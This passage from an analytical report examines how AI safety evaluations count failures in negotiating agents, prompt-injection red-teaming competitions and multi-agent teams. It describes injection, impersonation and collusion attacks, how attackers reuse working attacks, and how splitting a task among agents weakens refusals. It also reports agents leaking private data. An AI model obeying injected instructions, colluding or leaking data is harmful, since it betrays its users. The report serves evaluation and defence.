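But counting losses per negotiation makes an agent that rarely closes a deal look safer. Zhang and colleagues ran 192 further scenarios in which the agent bought goods and resold them. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of its deals, but it walked away from 66% of the scenarios, so only about 11% of all its negotiations ended in a loss (own arithmetic). The 32.6% is the risk of a loss once the agent has agreed to buy, and the 11% is the risk when it is sent to negotiate. Neither figure includes the profit it missed by walking away. In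 total, it failed to earn 80% of the available profit, compared with 29% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Zhu and colleagues also measured overpayment, meaning a price above the retail price, but they defined that rate per deal, so it cannot be compared directly with the over-budget rate. If 10% of deals were overpriced and the agents reached a deal in 40% of negotiations, the rate per negotiation would be 4%. The paper is inconsistent about this definition, because the overpayment formula in its summary table divides by all negotiations.

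For a user who delegates many purchases, the risk per buyer may matter most. If each negotiation carried an independent 11.8% risk, a Qwen2.5-7B buyer would have a 71% chance of exceeding its budget at least once in ten negotiations. At GPT-4o-mini's lower rate, the chance would be about 4% (own arithmetic). Both figures assume the study's mix of budgets, which is harsher than most users would set. Counted per model, the rate is 100%, because all nine models overspent at least once.

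None of these rates reflects the size of the loss. A buyer that exceeds its budget by one dollar counts the same as one that exceeds it by thousands. Zhu and colleagues compared what buyers paid in the 39 cases where all seven pairings of models reached a deal. GPT-3.5 paid 2.1% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from a copy of itself. That figure is based on total dollars, so expensive products count for more. The average discount, which weights products equally, was 3.0% for GPT-3.5 and 6.1% for DeepSeek-R1, equivalent to GPT-3.5 paying about 3.3% more (own arithmetic).

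Zhu and colleagues write that the seller "earns 14.13% less" when it is GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1, but this figure is for revenue, and the percentage fall in profit is much larger. One of their products, a Toyota Camry, has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discounts in the two pairings, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 would lower the seller's revenue on that car by 12% and its profit by 81%, from about $3,750 to $715 (own arithmetic).

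Losses can also accumulate until the agent runs out of money. Zhang and colleagues chained negotiations into sessions. The agent started each session with $100 and paid $8 per period plus $1 per round, whether or not it reached a deal, so a failed negotiation counted as a loss instead of zero. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions and Grok 4.20 in one of four, while the five strongest models survived every session. With so few sessions, the survival rates are rough estimates.

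Misconduct during the talks can also be counted per message. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of a six-party test, reports the share of proposals that are "wrong deals", in which an agent proposes terms below its own minimum. For leaks of an agent's secret scores, a language model reads the entire conversation and judges whether one occurred. If each of 24 proposals had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 71% of games would contain at least one wrong deal (own arithmetic). A wrong-deal rate of 5% and a leak rate of 20% would therefore not show that leaks occurred in more games. The misaligned emails in the simulated vending market showed the same gap between per-message and per-game rates.

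### Why the average of both parties hides exploitation

In a bargain over price alone, every dollar that one side gains comes from the other. Let $p$ be the price, $r_b$ the most the buyer would pay and $r_s$ the least the seller would accept. The average gain of the two parties is

$$\frac{(r_b - p) + (p - r_s)}{2} = \frac{r_b - r_s}{2}$$

Averaging the buyer's and seller's gains cancels out the price. If the buyer will pay at most $100 and the seller will accept no less than $60, a price of $80 gives each side $20. A price of $61 gives the buyer $39 and the seller $1, but the average is still $20. A strong buyer could therefore take almost all the surplus, the gap between the two limits, from a weak seller in every deal without changing the score. If failed negotiations count as zero, the average equals the deal rate times half the surplus, so it measures only how often the parties agree.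 The price also cancels out when a model plays against itself and the evaluator averages its gains over both roles.

Separate averages for buyers and sellers can also hide exploitation if a model exploits its partner equally often in both roles. Reporting the smaller of the two gains in each deal avoids this, as does the Rawlsian rule for two-player dilemmas.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) added up only the customers' gains, so prices affected the total. In the larger version of its simulated market, agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. A customer gained the order's value minus its price if the order met all their requirements, and lost the whole price if it missed any. If the businesses' revenue had also been counted, the prices would have cancelled out and overcharging a customer would not have changed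 the total.

Even a total for one side can hide who was harmed. The researchers set the value of an order at twice the average price, so suppose an order costs $20 and is worth $40. If 90 customers get what they wanted and 10 pay for something unusable, those 10 lose $20 each and the total gain is $1,600. The total is also $1,600 if 80 customers get what they wanted and 20 buy nothing, but then no customer loses money (own arithmetic).

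The customers' total also leaves out unfairness between sellers. Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. If a later offer is equally good, choosing the first doesn't hurt the customer, but the slower business loses the sale.

### An agent's own effect and its partner's

The two sides of a negotiation are not independent observations, because each party's gain depends on the other party. The direction of this dependence changes with how failed deals are counted. Suppose four negotiations over 100 points end 70–30, 30–70, and twice without a deal. Among the two deals, the correlation between the parties' gains is −1, because one side's gain is the other's loss. With the failures included as zeros, the correlation is about +0.5, because both sides get nothing when talks fail (own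 arithmetic).

Psychologists who study couples face the same problem, since one spouse's satisfaction may depend on both spouses' traits. They use the actor-partner interdependence model, which has one equation for each member of the pair:

$$Y_1 = c + aX_1 + pX_2 + e_1 \qquad Y_2 = c + aX_2 + pX_1 + e_2$$

For negotiating agents, $Y$ could be an agent's gain and $X$ the warmth of its instructions. The actor effect $a$ is then the effect of the agent's own instructions on its gain, and the partner effect $p$ is the effect of the other agent's instructions on that gain. The model allows the unexplained parts of the two gains, $e_1$ and $e_2$, to be correlated. In deals with a fixed surplus, $Y_1 + Y_2$ is constant, so $p = -a$ and $e_1 = -e_2$. The second party's row in the data then adds no information.

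Buyers and sellers have different roles, so each role needs its own pair of effects. In Zhu and colleagues' results, replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 as the buyer lowered the buyer's discount by 3.1 percentage points when DeepSeek-R1 was the seller. The same replacement on the seller's side raised the discount by 11.2 points when DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer. The partner effect on the buyer's discount was therefore more than three times the actor effect (own arithmetic), possibly because only the seller knew the wholesale cost. A company that judged its buying agent by the discounts the agent obtained in a real market would partly be measuring which sellers the agent happened to meet.

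A round robin reduces this problem because all agents face nearly the same partners. Vaccaro and colleagues used one, and their regressions include an agent's own warmth and dominance but not its partner's. Leaving out the partner's traits should barely distort the estimated effects of the agent's own traits, since an agent's warmth is almost unrelated to which partners it met. But the regressions cannot estimate how much a warm partner helps or hurts. Their standard errors do account for the dependence within pairs and between one agent's negotiations.

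Zhang and colleagues pair every model with the same simulated counterpart, so a gap between two models must come from the models or from chance. But because the counterpart is a fixed program, this method cannot show how one model's behaviour would change another's.

When the same agents negotiate repeatedly, the dependence extends across deals, because an early betrayal can affect every later offer. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which studies repeated negotiations among several parties, therefore computes the agreement rate and surplus within each complete run and then averages over runs.

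## Red-teaming competitions: per attempt, per scenario and per model

In red-teaming, people or programs attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Evaluators can calculate this rate per attempt, per scenario that attackers tried many times, or per model. Because attackers often make thousands of attempts, these units can give very different rates.

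In the competitions discussed here, human attackers targeted single AI agents. Most of the attacks were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that an agent receives. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page.

### Five rates from one competition

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results.

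In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's emails, and attackers tried to make it take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final reply did not reveal the attack. Attackers could see how the agent reacted before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. The percentages for attempts and submissions below are this report's own calculations.

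| What is counted | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8,648 of 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Attempts submitted for judging | 8,648 of 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 of 37 | 35% |
| Scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| Models | 13 of 13 | 100% |

Dziemian and colleagues define the attack success rate as successes divided by all attempts. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Gemini's rate is 17 times as high per attempt but less than three times as high per scenario. Counted per model, the two are equal, because attackers succeeded at least once against both. CAISI notes that models differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found. Gemini had about 28 times as many as Claude Opus 4.5 (own arithmetic), partly because it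 received more attempts.

The gap between the models also depends on whether an attack counts as successful only when the agent conceals it from the user. An agent that leaks a user's data has done harm even if it then tells the user. The published pass rates imply that Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Gemini in about 16%. Without the concealment requirement, Gemini's rate is therefore about eight times Claude's, down from 17 times (own arithmetic).

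### A 100% rate from 1.8 million attempts

An earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, produced an even wider gap between the per-attempt and per-scenario rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% (own arithmetic). Yet participants broke every model repeatedly in every scenario, which the paper calls a "100% behavior ASR" (attack success rate).

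The 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations. One success in each, or 0.05% of all attempts, would produce the 100% figure. With about 1,860 attempts per combination, a model that resisted 99.75% of attempts in every scenario would still fail in about 99% of scenarios if the attempts were independent (own arithmetic). The 100% figure therefore shows that none of these models could withstand an attack on this scale, but not whether breaking them took ten attempts or a thousand.

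Zou and colleagues also give an overall success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the 3.4%. This rate is per user session, and a session may contain several attempts. The two figures would agree if sessions averaged 3.7 attempts, though the paper's averaging over models could also explain part of the difference.

A fourth figure comes from a benchmark of 4,700 attacks selected from the competition. One attack from this set broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks most models approached 100%. These rates are high because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model, whereas the 3.4% also counts all of the participants' failed attempts.

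### Success within k attempts

Success within *k* attempts is the chance that an attacker with *k* tries succeeds at least once. At *k* = 1 it is the rate per attempt, and as *k* grows it approaches the share of scenarios that can be broken at all. If an attempt in scenario $s$ succeeds with probability $p_s$, and there are $S$ scenarios, then with independent attempts within each scenario

$$\text{success within } k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[1-(1-p_s)^k\big]$$

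Evaluators can also calculate it from recorded attempts. If $c$ of $n$ attempts in a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose attackers made 200 attempts in each of two scenarios and succeeded once in the first and 20 times in the second. Both scenarios count as broken, but the chance of success within ten attempts is 5% in the first and 66% in the second.

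Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives this measure for three values of *k*. Gray Swan ran a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. It chose attacks from its competitions that had worked on many models. The last column is this report's own extrapolation from the first and treats all scenarios as equally hard.

| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 15 | *k* = 15, extrapolated |
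|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The extrapolation for Fable 5.1 uses the more exact rate of 0.07%, from five successes in 7,124 runs, so all three of the model's published figures depend on those five successes. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, at 9.2% for *k* = 15, and most of those models were between 24% and 53%.

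The overall figure also combines settings with different success rates. At *k* = 15, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. Weighting these three settings equally would give an overall rate of 1.5% instead of 1.0% (own arithmetic).

Weighting may matter even at *k* = 1. Anthropic's per-run success rates for Fable 5 in the same passage average about 1.25% (own arithmetic), roughly twice the 0.6% in the table. This could happen if one figure weights every run equally and the other weights every scenario equally.

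### Why the average does not extrapolate

Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of success per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half, so their average success rate is 5% per attempt. If they make 100 attempts at each scenario, they will break about 50% of scenarios, because the other half can't be broken. Applying the formula for independent attempts to the 5% average would wrongly predict 99.4%.

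The average success rate per attempt includes repeat successes in scenarios that attackers have already broken. If attempts within each scenario are independent and attackers try every scenario equally often, extrapolating from this average therefore overestimates the share of broken scenarios, unless all scenarios are equally hard.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers succeeded against that model in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Extrapolating from the 4.7% as if every case were equally vulnerable repeats the same error, giving 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. A simple model fits much better if it assumes that 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance per attempt and the rest have none, which predicts 4.7%, 34% and 63% (own arithmetic). Other mixtures would fit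 too, and the remaining 37% might include cases where an attack would succeed after a thousand attempts.

The table below makes the same comparison for four tests. The observed figures for the last two come from Anthropic, and the predictions are this report's own arithmetic.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
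| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | about 324 | 0.5% | 80% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 | 2.68% | 99.6% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 23% | 9% |

The competition row assumes that participants spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios. They could choose which scenarios to attempt, so part of that gap may come from scenarios that few people tried.

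Extrapolation can also underestimate the risk if attackers learn. Suppose someone has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt for the first 100 attempts, then discovers a method that works 20% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the first 100 attempts would predict about a 10% chance of at least one success in the next 100, but success would be almost certain. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes mostly accumulated at a steady rate, but for several models they sped up between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and reused it.

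### Attackers in the denominator

A rate per attempt depends on who made the attempts. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or around 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others (own arithmetic). The published rates therefore mainly reflect attempts by those 50 people.

Differences in attackers' skill can even reverse a ranking of models. Suppose experts succeed in 5% of attempts on model A and 2.5% on model B, while beginners succeed in 0.5% on A and 0.25% on B. Both groups succeed half as often on B. But if experts make 20% of the attempts on A and 80% of those on B, the overall success rate per attempt is 1.4% for A and about 2.1% for B.

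Dziemian and colleagues argue that differences in attention do not explain their ranking of the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the success rate, and the ranking stayed largely stable during the competition. The organisers also hid the models' names, so participants could not choose targets by reputation. This makes the large gaps between models credible, but a similar number of attackers does not guarantee similar skill or effort when a few people make most of the attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the absolute success rates as measures of security in real use.

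The mix of attack types also affects a model's measured risk. In the 2025 competition, 5.7% of direct attacks (those in which the participant chats with the agent) succeeded, compared with 27.1% of indirect ones. If two models both had these rates, but indirect attacks made up 20% of the sessions for one and 50% for the other, their overall attack success rates would be 10% and 16% (own arithmetic). In the later competition, three models were not tested on the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, because they could not process images. Gemini was weakest in those scenarios, with an attack success rate of 16.2%.

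Models that join a competition late face attackers who have already practised. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the rate for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5.1 joined the later competition only for the second main wave, so it was tested on fewer scenarios, by participants who had already had time to learn.

Prizes also influence how many attempts people make after their first success. The 2025 competition rewarded the total number of successes as well as speed and first breaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave people a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked. If a participant fails 20 times, succeeds, and then succeeds with 30 slight variations, the success rate is 31 out of 51, or 61%. Had the participant stopped at the first success, it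 would have been 1 out of 21, or 5%. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a variation with one changed word would still count as a new attempt.

Automated attackers can make the same number of attempts on every model, but the success rate still depends on how strong the attacker is. Anthropic reports tests in which Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack models, had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. An older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. A stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1, reversing which model had the higher rate.

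### The first success and its cost

The argument for counting scenarios or models is that a single success may be enough to harm a defender. Zou and colleagues call even a small success rate concerning because one exploit can compromise an entire system. An attacker who fails 199 times and then steals a password still has the password.

Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. If an attacker sends a different untested attack to each of 1,000 agents, and 0.5% of the attacks work, the attacker compromises about five agents. But the attacker could instead find one attack that works and send it to all 1,000. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. At that rate, the same 1,000 messages would compromise about 500 agents (own arithmetic). This estimate is pessimistic because the reruns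 used the same scenario, while real users' tasks vary.

The argument for reporting the rate per attempt is that attackers have limited time and may get caught. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 5% chance that the defender notices and blocks the attacker. An attacker with a 0.5% success rate per attempt then has a 9% chance of succeeding before being blocked, while one with an 8.5% rate has a 65% chance (own arithmetic). With unlimited attempts and no detection, both would eventually succeed, so counting only whether they ever succeed would hide this difference.

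Counting only scenarios can also make a safeguard look useless. The stronger version of Shade succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. After Anthropic added a filter that looks for injected instructions, Shade still succeeded in all 40, but its success rate per attempt fell from 90.93% to 18.21%. If every scenario were equally hard, the average number of attempts needed for a first success would rise from 1.1 to 5.5 (own arithmetic). The filter is a real improvement, but it would do little to stop an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

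However, the average rate is an imperfect measure of how many attempts a success takes. In the earlier example, a success takes ten attempts on average in half of the scenarios and is impossible in the others, although the average rate of 5% implies 20 attempts. Either the distribution of rates over scenarios or the success rate within *k* attempts, for several values of *k*, would show this difference.

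Neither measure predicts how often attacks succeed in practice. Participants in the later competition could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to provoke. The organisers had also asked for some providers' extra safeguards to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

### What "at least one success" can rank

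One successful attack shows that a model is not immune. Knowing only that a model was broken at least once does not help rank the 13 models in the later competition or the 22 in the earlier one, because participants broke all of them. A model they failed to break would have been a candidate for the most robust only if it had faced as many attempts by equally skilled people as the others. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, similarly notes that 6,000 failed attempts in one test give no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

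Counting broken scenarios can rank models if some scenarios remain unbroken and every model faces the same number of attempts. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts attackers had. Attackers broke Fable 5.1 in 9% of web-browsing scenarios and 14% of scenarios where it operated a computer through its screen, but they had only ten attempts per scenario in browsing, compared with 200 in computer use. Per attempt, they succeeded about 38 times as often in browsing (own arithmetic).

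When successful attacks are rare, the per-attempt and per-scenario rates can also disagree by chance. In the computer-operating test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, in two scenarios, while attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better per attempt but worse per scenario. Anthropic attributes the per-attempt difference to noise, and a difference of one scenario is no stronger evidence that one model is safer.

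Running the same attacks on every model removes the differences in effort but introduces a bias from how the attacks were chosen. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, or slightly fewer for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition, did better than Qwen3 VL 235B (45% compared with 53%). But participants had developed 44 of the attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of those worked again, making up roughly a third or more of its failures (own arithmetic). A model that had not taken part would have no such attacks in the set. Anthropic therefore reports its benchmark results only for models that participants had not targeted.

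This also complicates comparisons over time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's competition ran in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026, and in April, June, July and August. The organisers planned new scenarios and current models for each edition, so a lower rate later could reflect harder scenarios or less practised attackers rather than safer models.

The model named in a results table may not be the one that failed. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In the coding test with the older version of Shade, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses recorded under Fable 5.1's name. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published 9.26% therefore fairly describes the product that users get, but gives almost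 no information about Fable 5.1 itself.

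## Teams of agents: one failing member, one leaking channel or the final result

In a team, several agents work on one task for one user. Typically a coordinator splits the job among the other agents, and the user sees only the result. An evaluator can look for failures in each member's conduct, in the channels members use to exchange information, or in the final output.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare system that returned a clean appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that handled verification. An audit of the final output finds no failure, an audit of the messages finds one, and a count by member gives one failing agent out of two.

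A team can also fail when no member does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that harmless quirks in single agents add up to unwanted results for the group. For example, if a drafting agent leaves safety checks to the reviewer, and the reviewer treats the draft as already checked, a dangerous document goes out even though neither agent broke an instruction.

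### Leaks between agents and leaks to the user

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with typically 29 private facts and required about three of them. The evaluators counted a leak when any of the other facts appeared where it should not. Each model did every task alone and again as a two-agent team, with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

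| Where private facts leaked | Single agent | Two-agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Every row uses one run as the unit of analysis, and the rows differ only in where the evaluator looks for leaks. The team is less likely than the single agent to leak in its final output, but 1.6 times as likely to leak when leaks through any channel are counted.

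An any-channel rate has the same limits as an any-agent rate. It cannot be lower than the rate of the leakiest channel, here 68.8%, and it would have been 88% if the channels had leaked independently (own arithmetic). The measured rate of 68.9% is close to the minimum because the leaks mostly occurred in the same runs. Every run with a leak in memory also had one elsewhere, and only about 0.1% of runs leaked in the final output but not in the messages. An auditor who read only the messages would have found nearly every leaking run.

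The abstract states that audits of final outputs "miss 41.7% of violations", but 41.7% is the share of all team runs (2,076 of 4,979) in which an internal channel leaked and the output was clean. An output audit would miss 61% of the runs that leaked anywhere (own arithmetic).

The share of leaks missed by checking only final outputs is a poor guide to which model is safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a higher share missed than GPT-4o-mini (88% versus 45%) but leaked in far fewer of its runs (28% versus 75%; own arithmetic). Claude's share is high because almost none of its final outputs contained a leak. The ranking of some models also depends on the channel measured. GPT-4o leaked less often than Llama 3.3 in final outputs (17% versus 27%) but more often in messages (77% versus 68%).

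Whether a leak in a message between agents is a harm depends on who can read the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that systems log and store these messages, that an attacker or hosting company might get access to them, and that privacy laws require organisations to limit internal sharing too. But if both agents work for the same hospital on the same server, no outsider has learned anything. El Yagoubi and colleagues also say that comparing final outputs is the only fair technical comparison between a single agent and a team.

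The any-channel comparison is also uneven because it checks one channel for the single agent and three for the team. Single agents can leak data before they answer too, for example through requests to outside software. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents passed private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Part of the rise from 43% to 69% therefore comes from checking more channels.

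False alarms probably explain little of the 69%, although checking more channels creates more chances for them. The detection method wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean text segments. If each of three channels independently had that error rate, the method would flag 14% of clean runs (own calculation). But some of those false alarms would have flagged only memory, and memory was never the only flagged channel.

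The ranking of the channels by leak rate is less stable than the main results suggest. In a smaller set of scenarios without attackers, which El Yagoubi and colleagues used to test defences, final outputs leaked in 48% of runs and internal channels in 31%. A filter on final outputs cut their leak rate to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. They describe this filter as 98% effective, but the share of runs with a leak in any channel would fall only from at least 48% to about 31% (own arithmetic).

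### Attacks on a team of four

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four specialised agents against 250 attacks, 50 of each of five types. Two of the types were indirect prompt injections and direct ones, which add a malicious instruction to the user's own request. In an impersonation attack, the request claims to come from someone in authority. In a colluding-agents attack, the attacker rewrites some members' instructions so that they work together towards a harmful goal. In a contradicting-agents attack, two members with similar jobs give conflicting information. A later version of *TAMAS* (2025) has 300 attacks of six types.

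The researchers arranged each team in three ways. In the first, a central orchestrator planned the work and delegated every step. In the second, the agents took turns in a fixed order. In the third, each agent chose who went next.

Every attack had one of four outcomes: an immediate refusal, a delayed refusal, an attempt that stopped short, or a completed attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that were completed, so it counts each attack on the whole team once, regardless of how many members took part. The table shows our own averages of the published rates across the five models, all of them older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

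| Attack | Completed, orchestrator | Completed, fixed order | Completed, agents choose | Stopped short, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 80% | 69% | 53% | 14% |
| Indirect injection | 16% | 38% | 42% | 63% |
| Impersonation | 74% | 70% | 76% | 11% |
| Colluding agents | 15% | 28% | 38% | 68% |
| Contradicting agents | 53% | 66% | 57% | 37% |

Collusion has the lowest success rate, 27% on average, partly because of how the benchmark defines success. A direct injection succeeds as soon as any agent uses the malicious tool, which makes its rate an any-agent rate. Collusion succeeds only if more than one agent takes a harmful step in sequence, so its rate is closer to an all-agents rate. If two colluders each took their step in 52% of runs, independently, both would do so in 27% of runs and at least one in 77% (own arithmetic). Kavathekar and colleagues did observe one agent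 starting the attack and the next failing to continue it.

Including incomplete attempts would raise collusion to 95%, above impersonation at 84% (own arithmetic). That count would be a poor measure of the models' own tendencies, because the attacker had told the colluders to misbehave. The category of incomplete attempts is also broad, since it includes indirect injections, where the orchestrator often ignored the planted instruction and so hardly attempted harm.

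A team that fails at most harmless tasks can still be easy to misuse. With an orchestrator, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 9% of harmless tasks and 94% of direct injections. Kavathekar and colleagues noticed that the Gemini models often simulated steps instead of using their tools to carry them out. That probably caused many multi-step tasks to fail, while an injection needed only one tool call to succeed.

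### Adding members and splitting the work

The any-agent rate rises with team size even if each member stays equally reliable. If agents fail independently, a team of 1,000 with a per-agent failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance at 5%, the per-agent rate could be no higher than about 1 in 19,500 (own arithmetic).

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor later reviewed every action.

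One failure rate from this project is per run. When the agents still shared a single machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. A rate per agent would make no sense here, because the agents' combined demand exhausted the machine, much as the combined catch emptied the lake in the fishing games.

The any-agent formula assumes that each new member adds a full share of risk, but a larger team often splits the same work into smaller pieces. Suppose a task takes 400 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful.

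| Who does the work | Per-agent rate | Any-agent rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent takes all 400 actions | 33% | 33% |
| Four agents take 100 actions each | 9.5% | 33% |
| Four agents take 400 actions each | 33% | 80% |

Splitting the work doesn't change the danger, but the per-agent rate makes the team look more than three times as safe. In the bottom row, the danger rises because the team takes four times as many actions. Comparing that team with one agent that takes 400 actions would mix the effect of teamwork with the effect of taking more actions.

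A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent and the team the same task and the same budget of actions or computing, and scores both on the same final harm. AgentLeak meets two of these conditions when it compares final outputs, since the same model did the same task in both settings. The budget may still differ, because a two-agent team can process the material twice, and some of the drop from 43% to 27% might come from that second pass. A better control would be a single agent that drafts an answer and then reviews it. Running the single agent twice and counting a leak in either run would not be a good control, because the extra run raises the measured leak rate, just as repeated attacks on one target raise the success rate.

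The Fermat project shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of team size. Its team of 1,000 agents used a third as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces) as an earlier effort that took dozens of agents 11 days. But the larger team also ran a newer model, started with 47 results that the earlier one had proved, and worked without a researcher to direct it, so the reduction cannot be credited to the number of agents.

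### The same design in different environments

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested how a team's design affects how often it carries out a malicious user's request. The study adapted three existing tests, which cover web browsing, desktop use and writing code, and ran them in 13 configurations. It scored each run once, by whether the run ended in the harm the user had asked for, so adding members to a team did not raise the rate merely by giving the study more agents to count.

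The table gives the share of harmful tasks that teams of GPT-4o agents completed.

| How the agents communicate | Web browsing | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| Through a central coordinator | 31% | 17.5% |
| In a chain, each passing work to the next | 16% | 42.5% |
| Directly, each with every other | 7% | 20.6% |

The central coordinator was the riskiest team design for browsing and the safest for code. A single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful browsing tasks. One of the three teams completed fewer, and the other two completed more. In desktop use, the single agent's rate was 4.5%, and all three teams had higher rates.

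The number of members had no consistent effect either. In browsing, teams with two, three and four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31% of harmful tasks. In coding, the rate fell from 25.6% with two agents to 17.5% with four. Letting agents see each other's full history slightly raised risk in four of six combinations of design and environment, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one.

Some of this is to be expected from probability alone. Suppose each of four agents independently complies with a harmful request 80% of the time. If one compliant agent is enough to cause the harm, it occurs in 99.8% of runs. If all four must comply, it occurs in 41% (own arithmetic). Adding agents raises the first figure and lowers the second, so a team's rate of final harm can rise or fall as it grows, while its any-agent rate only rises.

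However, the design changes how willing each agent is to help with a harmful request. An agent that receives one narrow instruction may not recognise the harmful plan behind it. In browsing tasks, GPT-4o refused 75% of harmful requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 40% to 45% when the work was split among specialists. In the chain of coding agents, each member saw only the output of the one before it, and early refusals fell to 8%. Agents that communicated directly could each see the whole objective, which may be why they refused more browsing tasks. The researchers offer these as possible explanations and have no theory that covers all their results.

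The effect also depends on the model. Splitting browsing work between two specialists raised harmful completions from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL. The newer GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every browsing configuration and at 0% in coding. A finding that teams are dangerous may therefore apply only to models that are already easy to misuse.

### Attempted and completed harm

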